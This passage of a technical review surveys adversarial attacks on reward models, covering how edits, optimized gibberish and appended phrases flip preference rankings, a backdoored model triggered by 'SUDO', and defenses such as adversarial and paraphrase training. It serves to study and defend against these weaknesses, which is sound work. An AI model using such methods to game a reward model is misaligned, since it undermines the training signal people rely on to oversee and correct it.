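The simplest check is a limit on the number of edits. It prevents rewrites like the one above, but changing one word can still change the meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

So attackers usually also require each new word to have the same part of speech as the old one and a similar embedding. TextFooler applies both rules and checks that the whole edited sentence is similar to the original. It still changed a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, and many readers would also call the edited review negative.

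Morris and colleagues measured how common such failures were. They ran TextFooler and the Genetic Attack on review classifiers and asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the edits preserved the meaning. The team proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the pass mark, but TextFooler's edits scored 3.28 and the Genetic Attack's 2.70. By a grammar checker's count, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the Genetic Attack's had more errors than the originals. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), another evaluation of attacks on classifiers, found that most attacks fooled their targets but often produced unnatural text and failed to preserve the original label.

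Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and rejected edits that added grammatical errors.

| Reviews | Meaning rating, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
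| MR (single sentences about films) | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

Attack success fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. Strict limits also reject harmless swaps, so this drop doesn't mean that 71% of the original attacks were invalid. The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop. Removing it raised success to between 53% and 87% across five datasets, while removing the grammar check added less than two points.

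These thresholds come from 2020 experiments on classifiers and may not suit a reward model. Deleting a single "not" from a 300-word answer may barely change the whole text's similarity to the original. A tester can set new thresholds by having people judge a sample of edits at several levels of similarity.

Fluency checks count grammatical errors or measure how likely the text is according to a language model. They can't detect a false statement written in good English. In a reward-model test, they matter most for the preferred response, because clumsy edits can make it worse than the other response, while clumsy edits to the dispreferred response usually leave the label correct.

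### Negation, numbers and code

Negation, numbers and code are especially hard to check because an edit can reverse the meaning of an answer while leaving the text almost the same. Each of these invented edits changes a single word or symbol.

| Original | Edited | A check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not take this with alcohol. | Do take this with alcohol. | Require the same negations |
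| Take 50 mg. | Take 500 mg. | Require the same numbers |
| `if age >= 18` | `if age > 18` | Run the program's tests |

All three would pass a limit on the number of edits, and probably most similarity and fluency checks. A tester can prevent many such errors by protecting these parts of the text, as *JevAdvBench* does by excluding digits from its character edits. But protecting "not" and "never" doesn't stop an attack from changing "rarely" to "often" or "safe" to "risky".

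### A language model as judge

A language model can read both edited responses and judge which is better, something none of the earlier checks does. *JevAdvBench*, whose target models choose among fixed answers, uses language models to check whether the correct answer survives each edit. The review has three stages:

1. A language model decides by majority vote whether the original answer still holds.
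2. This first review is lenient, so every edit that fooled any of the target models goes through a stricter one.
3. The stricter review tends to reject too much, so an edit is removed only if a language model from another provider agrees.

The review kept 93% of the sentence paraphrases but only 69% of the synonym swaps (571 of 822). The stricter stage checks only edits that fooled a model, so the total probably still includes some invalid edits that fooled no model, which would make the attack success rate slightly too low.

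For a reward model, the tester should ask the judge which edited response is better, not just whether the edits preserved the meaning. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the reward model disagrees with a stand-in for human judgment, such as a language model.

The main risk is that the judge shares the reward model's weaknesses. Both are usually built from language models, so a phrase that causes an error in one may cause the same error in the other. The tester would then discard a valid flip because the judge agreed with the reward model's mistaken ranking. Choosing a judge from a different model family may help, but the tester still needs human rankings to measure how often the judge is wrong.

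### Asking people to rank the pair again

The most direct check is to show people the edited pair and ask which response is better. Raters should see the prompt and the two responses in random order, without knowing which response people originally preferred or what the attacker changed. They should also be able to call a tie. For pairs that involve code or medical doses, the raters should know enough to spot an error.

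People's judgments of edited text depend on how the question is worded. Alzantot and colleagues, who created the Genetic Attack, reported that people still classified its edited texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. The rating of 2.70 in Morris and colleagues' study was for the same attack. Morris and colleagues asked about meaning because, they argue, people may call two passages similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. For a reward model, even a question about meaning checks the label only indirectly, because the label is a ranking of two responses.

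If the raters reverse the ranking, two more comparisons can show why. The first pairs the edited preferred response with the original dispreferred one, and the second pairs the original preferred response with the edited dispreferred one. If raters reverse the ranking only in the first, the edits damaged the preferred response. If they reverse it only in the second, the edits improved the dispreferred one. If they reverse it in neither, the ranking changes only when both responses are edited.

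Several of the main reward-model studies report no such re-ranking of their attacked pairs:

- Shen and colleagues state that edits should stay close to the original meaning, but report no human check of this. Their human evaluations cover other material: 100 items from a separate benchmark of similar instructions, and chatbot answers to 500 questions.
- *Preference Instability in Reward Models* requires the human ranking to survive in its definition. In practice, the paper relies on instructions to GPT-4o to preserve the meaning.
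- Tamber and colleagues rely on the original labels.
- Wu and colleagues made small-scale manual checks of the paraphrases in *reWordBench*, which they say come with no strict guarantee of equivalence.

An unknown share of the flips in these studies may therefore be invalid. That share is probably smallest for Tamber and colleagues' swaps, because they change only the dispreferred response and usually make it less readable.

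### Correcting the number of flips

A tester doesn't need to re-rank every flipped pair. In the earlier example, the reward model ranked 700 of 1,000 pairs correctly and the attack flipped 280 of them. Suppose people re-rank a random sample of 100 flipped pairs and find that the edits changed the human ordering in 30. The estimated number of valid flips is then

$$280 \times \frac{100 - 30}{100} = 196.$$

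The attack success rate falls from 40% to 28%. Because the sample covers more than a third of the flips, the 95% margin of error is only about 20 flips, or 7% of all flips. The number of valid flips is therefore probably between 176 and 216, which gives a success rate of 25% to 31%.

This calculation treats every reversal by the raters as an effect of the edits. But people often disagree about unedited pairs too. As a control, a second group of raters can rank the same 100 pairs in their original form. Suppose they contradict the recorded label on 20. If $t$ is the share of pairs whose ordering the edits really changed, and raters are equally unreliable on edited and unedited pairs, then

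$$0.30 = 0.20\,(1 - t) + 0.80\,t,$$

which gives $t = 1/6$. The estimate rises to about 233 valid flips, or a success rate of 33%. It is also less certain, because the correction magnifies the sampling error and the control group adds its own. The controls should be the same pairs as in the sample, since flipped pairs tend to have small margins and people may disagree about them more than about the average pair.

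Both estimates count only the valid flips the attack found. Most attacks stop at the first flip, so a pair with an invalid flip might also have a valid one that the attack never reached. The tester can reject the invalid edit and let the attack continue within its budget.

The reward model can also be wrong on the 420 pairs whose ranking didn't flip. If the edits ruined a preferred response, the model should have stopped ranking it first. Re-ranking a sample of these pairs would show how often it failed to.

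### Gibberish that outscores a good answer

An attack that turns a response into nonsense may still be valid, even if it seems to fail these checks. Tamber and colleagues define failure as a ranking error, so a reward model fails when it scores random or rejected text above a good answer, whether or not the text kept its meaning. A dispreferred response that has become gibberish is still worse than a good answer, so the pair keeps its label.

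Garbling part of a harmful response, such as the slur-generator guide, makes it less useful to anyone who wants to build the generator, so people might prefer the garbled version to the original. They would still prefer the refusal to both, so the reward model makes an error if it scores the garbled guide above the refusal.

The argument works only for edits to the dispreferred response, since a preferred response that turns into gibberish should no longer be preferred. In a dispreferred response, gibberish tests whether the reward model can recognise text that no one would want, which matters if a policy learns to produce it, while readable edits test whether the ranking stays the same when the wording changes. A tester who uses both should therefore report the two flip rates separately.

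## How easily reward models are flipped

Published attacks have flipped from about a quarter to almost all of the pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly. Much of this range comes from differences in how long the tests let an attack search, which pairs it starts from, and how readable the edited text has to stay.

### The first tests, in 2023

Shen and colleagues attacked reward models built on four language models: GPT2 (0.1 billion parameters), GPT2-XL (1.5 billion), GPT-J (6 billion) and LLaMa-7B. The comparisons came from four datasets, covering StackExchange answers, machine translations, summaries and paraphrased tweets. Besides the Vanilla Attack and the three search attacks, the team ran two character-level attacks, VIPER and DeepWordBug.

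Every model's accuracy fell on all four tasks as the edits accumulated. It fell least for LLaMa-7B and most for the smallest GPT2. Shen and colleagues published these results only as curves, which are better evidence that the weakness is widespread than of its size.

They also found that reward models, which can change their ranking when only the wording changes, can fail to change it when the meaning does. They paired instructions that look alike but need different answers, such as a question about the primary colors in subtractive color models and one about additive models. Given one instruction and both answers, the LLaMa-7B reward models scored the right answer higher only 53.6% of the time, averaged over the four datasets. Three of the researchers, voting by majority on 100 examples, chose correctly 82.8% of the time. A low flip rate therefore means little unless the model also has good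 ordinary accuracy, since a model that gave every text nearly the same score might also flip rarely.

### Long searches flip nearly every pair

Tamber and colleagues ran a much more thorough test in early 2026. They trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two public preference datasets, without any defense against attack. They took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one preferred and three dispreferred responses, and tried every kind of edit on the 300 dispreferred responses. All the models they tested ranked these responses correctly before the attack.

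| Kind of edit | Responses flipped | Average steps, failures counted as 512 | Average steps, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| String edits | 93.3% | 97.9 | about 68 |
| HotFlip swaps | 95.3% | 93.8 | about 73 |
| Masked-model swaps | 99.3% | 48.6 | about 45 |

The last column removes the failed attacks from the published averages. For string edits, 280 attacks succeeded and 20 failed, so the successful ones took an average of

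$$\frac{300 \times 97.9 - 20 \times 512}{280} \approx 68 \text{ steps}.$$

The 20 failures make up 7% of the attacks but 35% of the steps. When each failure counts as 512 steps, HotFlip appears slightly faster on average than string edits, but its successful attacks took slightly more steps. Masked-model swaps need the fewest steps on average, whether or not failures are included.

These attacks change a lot of text. If each step swaps one token, a response that flips after 45 steps may have 45 replaced tokens, which could be 30% of a 150-word answer. The results show that a long search can almost always turn a bad answer into one that the reward model scores above a good one, but not that swapping in a few synonyms would be enough.

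The reward model was very vulnerable to optimized edits, but it usually lowered the score for unrelated sentences that nobody had optimized. When Tamber and colleagues inserted such sentences into the preferred responses, the score rose in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 31.2% for a retriever and 21.1% for a reranker, a model that reorders search results. In one successful case, the attacker raised the score of a refusal to help build the slur generator by adding a line at the start that announced a jailbreak.

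### What a small budget hides

The beam search behind these results can score up to 131,072 versions of a response. On a pair whose longer answer has 300 words, the Vanilla Attack scores responses at most 602 times, which is enough for just over two steps of the beam search. At 45 steps, a successful masked-model attack needs about 11,500 scorings. The 99.3% success rate at the full budget is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could do with only 602 scorings.

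Tamber and colleagues used string edits to measure the effect of the budget on retrievers. They compared an ordinary retriever with one they had trained to resist such edits. An attack succeeded if it moved an irrelevant passage to the top of the search results.

| Retriever | Success with up to 8,192 scorings | Success with up to 131,072 scorings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Trained against string edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

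The training seems to stop most attacks with the smaller budget, cutting their success rate by 87%, but it cuts the rate by only 22% with the larger one. A tester who ran only the smaller search might have declared the trained retriever safe.

The larger search doubled the number of beams and the number of variants tried for each, from eight to 16, and ran for 512 steps instead of 128. Because the width and the number of steps both increased, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. The same pattern probably holds for reward models, because Tamber and colleagues attack them with the same kind of search, but the percentages could be quite different.

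A small search budget is reasonable for testing how well a reward model withstands casual tampering, but it is a mistake to report the result as general robustness. If attacks are still succeeding at a steady rate when the budget runs out, a longer search would probably find more flips.

### Rewording and appended phrases

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) tests attacks that produce readable text and need few scorings by the reward model. Gradient-guided paraphrasing needs at most 32 scorings per pair, and appending warnings and endorsements needs at most 12. The table covers 2,312 human comparisons about harmlessness from Anthropic HH, a public preference dataset.

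| Reward model | Accuracy before | Flipped by paraphrasing | Adversarial accuracy | Flipped by phrases | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.5% | 36.0% | 39.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 39.7% | 33.1% | 42.7% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 24.8% | 76.0% | 12.7% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 51.2% | 26.6% | 54.2% |

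The flip rates count only pairs that each model ranked correctly at first, so paraphrasing reduces the first model's accuracy to $0.619 \times (1 - 0.410) \approx 0.365$.

That accuracy is worse than chance, but the comparison is not quite fair. The attack skips pairs that the model already ranked wrongly, so accuracy can only go down.

Poisoned-Reward-7B has the lowest flip rates when text is reworded, although its developers planted a backdoor in it. Adding the trigger word "SUDO" to the prompt flips 92.5% of its correct rankings. Testers can't learn whether a model has such a trigger from rewordings that never include it.

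On Anthropic HH, the appended phrases flipped fewer correct rankings than paraphrasing did for three of the four models. The pattern reversed on TruthfulQA, where the phrases flipped 85.0% of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's correct rankings and 99.4% of Beaver-7B's, compared with 63.1% and 60.0% for paraphrasing.

One reason may be that TruthfulQA answers can be very short. In the example about the Declaration of Independence, the dispreferred answer is only a date, so a nine-word endorsement makes up most of the text that the reward model scores. Readers who don't know the answer might also heed the warning, so these flips are weaker evidence of error than they appear from the percentages.

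### Why low initial accuracy matters

Under both attacks, the models with higher initial accuracy on Anthropic HH had lower flip rates. One possible explanation is that less accurate models get more of their correct rankings by luck. If a model gives two responses nearly equal scores, it may rank them correctly by chance, and a small edit can then reverse the ranking.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranked 38.1% of the pairs wrongly. If all of these errors occurred on pairs where its ranking was no better than a coin toss, it would have ranked about as many such pairs correctly by luck, and these would make up about 62% of its correct rankings. The paraphrasing attack flipped 41.0% of the correct rankings, so in principle every flip could have been on a pair that the model had ranked correctly by luck.

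The same calculation gives 89% for Beaver-7B and 35% for Poisoned-Reward-7B, and each share is also higher than that model's flip rate under either attack. These shares are probably too high, because some errors will be clear disagreements with the label rather than near-ties. Counting flips separately for pairs with small and large initial margins would show how well the explanation holds.

The low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the Skywork model is bad, since it scored 87.0% on RewardBench 2 in the same paper. The labels in Anthropic HH may be noisy, or they may reflect preferences that differ from those the model learned.

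On TruthfulQA, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranked only 28.4% of pairs correctly and Beaver-7B only 14.4%. Random guessing would get about 50% right, so the models must systematically favor the answers labeled as worse.

The labels may be partly to blame, because they don't come from people comparing the two answers. The preferred answers are the dataset's best answers. The dispreferred ones come from two Llama models and scored below 0.5 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answers. A correct answer in unusual words could fall below that threshold. The flip rates also come from an unrepresentative minority of pairs. Beaver-7B's 60.0%, for example, is 93 flips among about 155 pairs.

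This objection applies less to Tamber and colleagues' results. They kept only prompts that all their models had ranked correctly, so fewer of those rankings should be correct by luck. But because of this filter, their success rates don't apply to the benchmark as a whole.

### Edits chosen without seeing the scores

Most of the attacks so far use the reward model's scores, even if only to decide when to stop. Wu and colleagues instead applied fixed edits and measured how accuracy changed. They tested ten models that were among the leaders on the original RewardBench as of December 2024. Seven score each response separately, and three compare responses. Accuracy dropped for all ten, and some edits pushed it below chance.

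They also trained an ordinary reward model and reported its accuracy in the benchmark's four categories. The third column averages over all edits that apply to a category, and the last column covers only automatic paraphrasing.

| Category | Accuracy before | Accuracy after the edits | Drop from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
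| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

When edits are made without regard to the scores, the drop in accuracy understates the number of flips, because a flip can correct a wrong ranking. Suppose a model starts at 70.6% accuracy and random rewording reverses 20% of both its correct and its incorrect rankings. Its accuracy falls to $0.706 \times 0.8 + 0.294 \times 0.2 \approx 62.4\%$, a drop of only about eight points, although a fifth of the rankings changed.

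Even so, paraphrasing did much less damage in Wu and colleagues' tests than the 41.0% flip rate on Anthropic HH might suggest. They paraphrased each text once, whereas the gradient-guided attack rewrites both responses up to 15 times and stops at the first flip. A single paraphrase would flip fewer rankings than the 41.0% that repeated rewording can flip. The datasets and reward models also differ.

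In RewardBench's math problems, the preferred solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the dispreferred solution always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the reasoning unchanged, the reward models' accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. The preferred solutions lost reward and the dispreferred ones gained it. This suggests that the models had learned to favor the boxed format, and that some of their original accuracy came from this preference rather than from judging the mathematics.

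Among the seven models that score responses separately, the one that was most accurate before the edits lost its lead after 18 of the 28 edits. A developer who picks the top reward model on a leaderboard may therefore not get the one that is most accurate when the wording changes.

### One reward model, several attacks

Three of the studies attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which makes it possible to compare very different attacks on a single model.

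| Attack | Test material | Success rate | Search per response or pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | New prompts, compared with GPT-5's answers | 0% | None |
| Appended phrases | Anthropic HH | 36.0% | Up to 12 scorings |
| Gradient-guided paraphrasing | Anthropic HH | 41.0% | Up to 32 scorings |
| String edits | Filtered RewardBench 2 | 84.0% | Up to 131,072 scorings |
| HotFlip swaps | Filtered RewardBench 2 | 88.0% | Up to 131,072 scorings |
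| Masked-model swaps | Filtered RewardBench 2 | 93.7% | Up to 131,072 scorings |
| Optimized gibberish | New prompts, compared with GPT-5's answers | 97.6% and 100% | None after training |

The first and last rows come from *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (April 2026), the newest of these tests apart from the one on Anthropic HH. Random tokens received an average reward of −3.4, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers. So the reward model does not give high scores to all unfamiliar text, and an attacker has to find the particular gibberish that scores well.

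The gibberish attack does its searching in advance, while training a language model to write the responses. Training used 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight responses per prompt, so a single pass through the prompts requires scoring 80,000 responses. The trained attacker then wrote 800 responses to 100 new prompts without further search. In the more successful version, all 800 outscored GPT-5's answers. The weakness is therefore not tied to particular prompts, and the average computation per response falls as the attacker writes more of them.

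The material, the budget and the permitted edits all change from row to row, so the table isn't a controlled experiment. Still, its results are consistent with attacks succeeding more often when they use more search and face fewer restrictions on the text. A single figure for how easily this model flips would omit these differences.

### Larger models are not reliably harder to flip

Shen and colleagues (2023) found that robustness increased with model size, from GPT2 up to LLaMa-7B. They suggest that larger models capture more of the diversity of human language. But the four models also differed in developer, year and training text, and any of these differences could have produced the same order.

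Tamber and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, all built on Llama 3 models and trained on 26 million preference pairs. The figures in brackets are average numbers of steps, with failures counted as 512 steps.

| Size | String edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) | 0.46% |
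| 3 billion | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) | 2.01% |

The middle-sized model was the hardest to flip with all three kinds of edit. The largest resisted about as well as the smallest, but HotFlip needed fewer steps against it. Inserted sentences raised scores more often in larger models, though the rates were low at every size.

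Each success rate is based on 300 attacks, so a rate near 85% has a margin of error of about four points, or somewhat more because three responses share each prompt. The differences between the smallest and largest models on the three kinds of edit are therefore too small to mean much, but the middle model's 27-point lead on string edits is large enough to matter. But there is only one model of each size, so that lead may come from something particular to the middle model's training. The table is good evidence that size doesn't guarantee robustness, but it does little to show that 3 billion parameters is the best choice.

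Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using fixed edits. The ten models they tested ranged from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the small and large models had similar drops in accuracy.

Training may matter more than size. Tamber and colleagues trained their own reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the middle Skywork one. String edits flipped theirs 93.3% of the time, against 57.3% for Skywork's, and HotFlip swaps flipped it 95.3% of the time, against 68.3%. Skywork's model had learned from 26 million pairs of responses. That dataset wasn't public, so Tamber and colleagues used an older Skywork collection of 80,000 pairs and a second public dataset. More data can't be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model also learned from 26 million pairs and still flipped in 84% to 94% of the attacks.

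## Making a reward model harder to flip

Developers can train a reward model differently, or adjust its scores when they use it without changing the model. Changing the training has worked better so far. In the most thorough test, it roughly doubled the length of a successful attack for two of the three kinds of edit, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A long search still flipped the model's preference in most pairs.

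### Training on synonyms

ConvexDA, which Shen and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains the reward model on reworded versions of the human comparisons. It has five steps:

1. Make five versions of each comparison by replacing words in the responses with synonyms from WordNet or PPDB.
2. Convert each response into 768 numbers with SimCSE, a model that gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings.
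3. Compress the 768 numbers to two, so that every version becomes a point on a plane.
4. Find the convex hull of the points, which is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them, and pick a version at one of its corners.
5. Train on that version instead of the original.

The training set stays the same size, so training takes no more compute. The corners are the versions that differ most from the others, so one of them should give the model more variety than a version from the middle. But five points that don't all lie on one line have at least three corners, and the paper gives no rule for choosing among them. A synonym may also have changed the meaning of an unusual version, and ConvexDA still keeps the human label.

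Shen and colleagues measured ConvexDA's gains on their contrasting instructions, which look alike but need different answers, rather than on word-level attacks. With ConvexDA, a LLaMa-7B reward model picked the right answer for an instruction 56.5% of the time, up from 53.6%, and the right instruction for an answer 53.7% of the time, up from 49.4%. On ordinary test pairs, its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 75.8%. Training on synonyms teaches a model to ignore some changes in wording, so it is mildly reassuring that the model didn't get worse at detecting changes that call for a different answer.

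Nobody seems to have checked whether ConvexDA makes a reward model harder to flip. Shen and colleagues report attack results only for standard reward models. A test of ConvexDA should include synonyms from a source other than WordNet and PPDB, because the model will have trained on synonyms from those two.

### Penalising edits that raise the score

Tamber and colleagues used adversarial training, which means attacking the model during training and correcting the errors the attack finds. They made one edit to each response in a training batch and penalised the reward model if the edited text $\tilde{y}$ outscored the original $y$. The penalty, a squared hinge, is

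$$w \, \max\big(0,\; r(x, \tilde{y}) - r(x, y)\big)^2,$$

and they added it to the usual ranking loss. The weight $w$ sets the strength of the training. If the original scores 1.0 and the edited text 1.3, the penalty is $0.09w$. If the edited text scores 1.6, the penalty is four times as large, and if it scores 0.7, there is no penalty. The edits were string edits, HotFlip swaps or inserted sentences, depending on the version of the method.

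Training on single edits makes sense because an attack is a sequence of them. If no single edit could raise the score of any text, no sequence could either. But the training only covers texts one edit away from a natural response. After 50 edits, the text is unlike anything in the training data, and the model may no longer behave as trained.

The penalty also applies only to edits that raise a score, which an attacker would make to the dispreferred response. It doesn't address edits that lower the preferred response's score, and Tamber and colleagues didn't test those. A model that resists their attacks could still be vulnerable to the Vanilla Attack, which edits both responses.

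### Small shifts in the embeddings

Another version of the training changes no words at all. It uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method from image recognition, to shift the embeddings of the tokens in whatever direction most increases the loss. Tamber and colleagues started from a random shift, took one gradient step to increase the ranking loss, and pulled the result back if its length exceeded a limit $\epsilon$. They then trained the model to minimise

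$$L(e) + L(e + \delta), \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon,$$

where $L$ is the ranking loss, $e$ the original embeddings and $\delta$ the shift. The shift covers every token, including those in the prompt.

HotFlip uses the same gradient but must choose a real token. PGD can move an embedding anywhere within the limit, so it doesn't need to search the vocabulary. But swapping real words changes the embedding by a large amount, and a model that resists tiny changes may still be vulnerable to these swaps.

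The combined training applied PGD to the whole batch and gave each response one more edit, chosen at random from string edits, HotFlip swaps and inserted sentences. Training a reward model with 3 billion parameters this way took about nine hours on four Nvidia H100 processors.

### What the training achieved

The table shows how often the beam search flipped each version of the 3-billion-parameter model, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failures again count as 512 steps. The last column gives the share of sentence insertions that raised the preferred response's score. All training in the table used medium strength, the setting with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons.

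| Training | String edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% (97.9) | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) | 2.33% |
| String edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71.4) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76.2) | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (65.8) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (73.5) | 0.03% |
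| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61.3) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83.1) | 0.03% |

Combined training nearly tripled the average number of steps for string edits, but much of that increase comes from the extra failures, each of which adds 512 steps. Among successful attacks alone, the average after combined training was

$$\frac{276 - 0.373 \times 512}{0.627} \approx 136 \text{ steps},$$

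against about 68 for the standard model. The same calculation gives an increase from about 73 to 141 steps for HotFlip swaps and from about 45 to 70 for masked-model swaps. These figures probably understate the improvement. The responses that still flip after training are likely to be the ones that were easy to flip before, so the two averages don't cover the same responses.

Disappointingly, masked-model swaps, the only kind of edit in the table that the combined training didn't include, still succeeded 97.0% of the time. Even a single swap still raised the score fairly often. Some of these rises may be justified, as in the slur-generator example, but a developer who looked only at the string edits and HotFlip swaps would overestimate the model's robustness.

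HotFlip training at a much higher weight reduced attack success to 30.3% for string edits, 42.0% for HotFlip swaps and 89.7% for masked-model swaps, all well below the figures for medium-strength combined training. It was worse than combined training only on inserted sentences, at 1.04%. High-strength string-edit training helped mainly against string edits, cutting their success to 29.7% but leaving HotFlip swaps at 70.0% and masked-model swaps at 95.0%. The paper has no attack results for a combined reward model at high strength, which is the obvious next test.

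The 3-billion-parameter Skywork model had far more training data but, as far as Tamber and colleagues know, no adversarial training. Attacks on it needed more steps on average than attacks on the combined model, for all three kinds of edit. So a large amount of ordinary data may make a reward model as hard to flip as adversarial training on a small dataset does, though results for the larger Skywork model show that this isn't reliable. Nobody has reported results for a model trained with both.

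### The effect on ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training hardly reduced reward model accuracy, which Tamber and colleagues averaged over RewardBench 2 and a set of human preferences called PPE. It often makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images.

| Reward model | Standard | Combined, medium strength | Combined, high strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 63.3% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
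| 8 billion parameters | 66.9% | 67.8% | 67.1% |

The differences are small and have opposite signs at the two sizes. At medium strength, the loss on held-out comparisons fell slightly at both sizes, from 0.184 to 0.177 and from 0.157 to 0.154. One plausible reason is that the penalties stop the model from relying on accidental features of a small training set. The paper reports accuracy but no attack results for the 8-billion-parameter model, so its robustness is unknown.

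### Paraphrases help against fixed edits

Training on paraphrases may make a reward model less sensitive to wording. Tamber and colleagues used the language model Gemma 3 to paraphrase each response, then penalised the squared difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. Unlike the hinge penalty, this penalty also applies when the paraphrase lowers the score.

Training on paraphrases did little against the attacks Tamber and colleagues tested. Masked-model swaps still succeeded 98.7% of the time, and the average number of steps rose only from 48.6 to 61.3. Making the training stronger didn't help much. The rank correlation between training strength and robustness was at most 0.14 for the three kinds of edit, compared with 0.72 to 0.91 for HotFlip training. A correlation of 1 would mean that robustness always rises with strength. Tamber and colleagues therefore left paraphrases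 out of the combined training.

Wu and colleagues had reported better results a year earlier. They also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, then tested it on the fixed edits in *reWordBench*.

| Category | Standard model, before and after the edits | Paraphrase-trained model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
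| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The drop in accuracy roughly halved in the two chat categories and shrank in the others. Comparing the scores directly also worked better than using the paraphrases for data augmentation. On Chat, it reduced the drop from 15.3 points to 7.9, while data augmentation reduced it only to 12.2.

The paraphrase-trained model lost less accuracy to the edits, but it started 1.7 to 5.7 points below the standard model in every category. On Safety it was still less accurate after the edits, so its smaller drop there was not an improvement. In the other three categories, it was 3.2 to 4.3 points more accurate than the standard model after the edits.

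Oddly, training on paraphrases did not consistently make the model more robust to them. The accuracy lost to paraphrasing fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points on Chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on Safety, but it barely changed on Chat Hard and rose slightly on Reasoning. In those last two categories, most of the benefit came on other edits, such as typos and added punctuation, which the model had never trained on.

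The two papers used different data and models, but they probably reached different conclusions mainly because they used different attacks. A fixed edit is one try, while the beam search can make up to 131,072. If training halves the typical effect of an edit on the score, many fixed edits will be too weak to flip a ranking, and accuracy will fall much less. But an attacker who keeps only the helpful edits can compensate by making about twice as many. Paraphrases are also fluent, so training on them doesn't expose the model to the garbled text that string edits and HotFlip swaps produce. Paraphrase training is reasonable protection against users who phrase things differently, but not against someone searching for errors.

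### Training on responses the model scores wrongly

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) generate new responses instead of editing existing ones. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model's scores to steer a language model towards good responses that score badly and bad responses that score well.

To get a good response with a low score, REFORM starts with a language model trained on human preferences. At each position it takes the five most probable next tokens and chooses the token $t$ that minimises

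$$r(x, y_{<i}, t) - \alpha \log \pi(t \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the response so far, $\pi$ the language model's probability and $\alpha$ the weight given to fluency. The paper prints a plus sign before $\alpha$, which for a positive $\alpha$ would favour improbable tokens, the opposite of its stated aim. To get a bad response with a high score, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and chooses tokens that raise the reward. Both searches score unfinished responses with a reward model trained on complete ones, which Pathmanathan and Huang accept as an approximation.

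REFORM relies on the language model to keep the label correct. If the model has learned to refuse harmful requests, any response built from its five most likely tokens at each step should still be a refusal. In one example, a user asks how to attack a bank's computers and cause a panic. REFORM produced a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals, which scored −1.2, while the dataset's dispreferred response, which describes several ways to carry out the attack, scored 2.1. The dataset's preferred response also describes an attack and scored 3.3, so this pair wasn't a good guide to harmlessness.

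Pathmanathan and Huang generated such responses for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, citing evidence that these pairs influence training the most. They kept a generated response only if it flipped the ranking against the original opponent, added the corrected pairs to the training data, and trained a new reward model from scratch. According to their table, the data grew from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs on Anthropic HH and from 73,907 to 81,297 on PKU BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Both datasets grew by 10%, the increase we would expect if each selected pair had produced two new pairs and the filter had removed none.

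| Reward model | Anthropic HH | PKU BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.28% | 68.75% |
| REFORM, trained from scratch | 62.69% | 67.01% |
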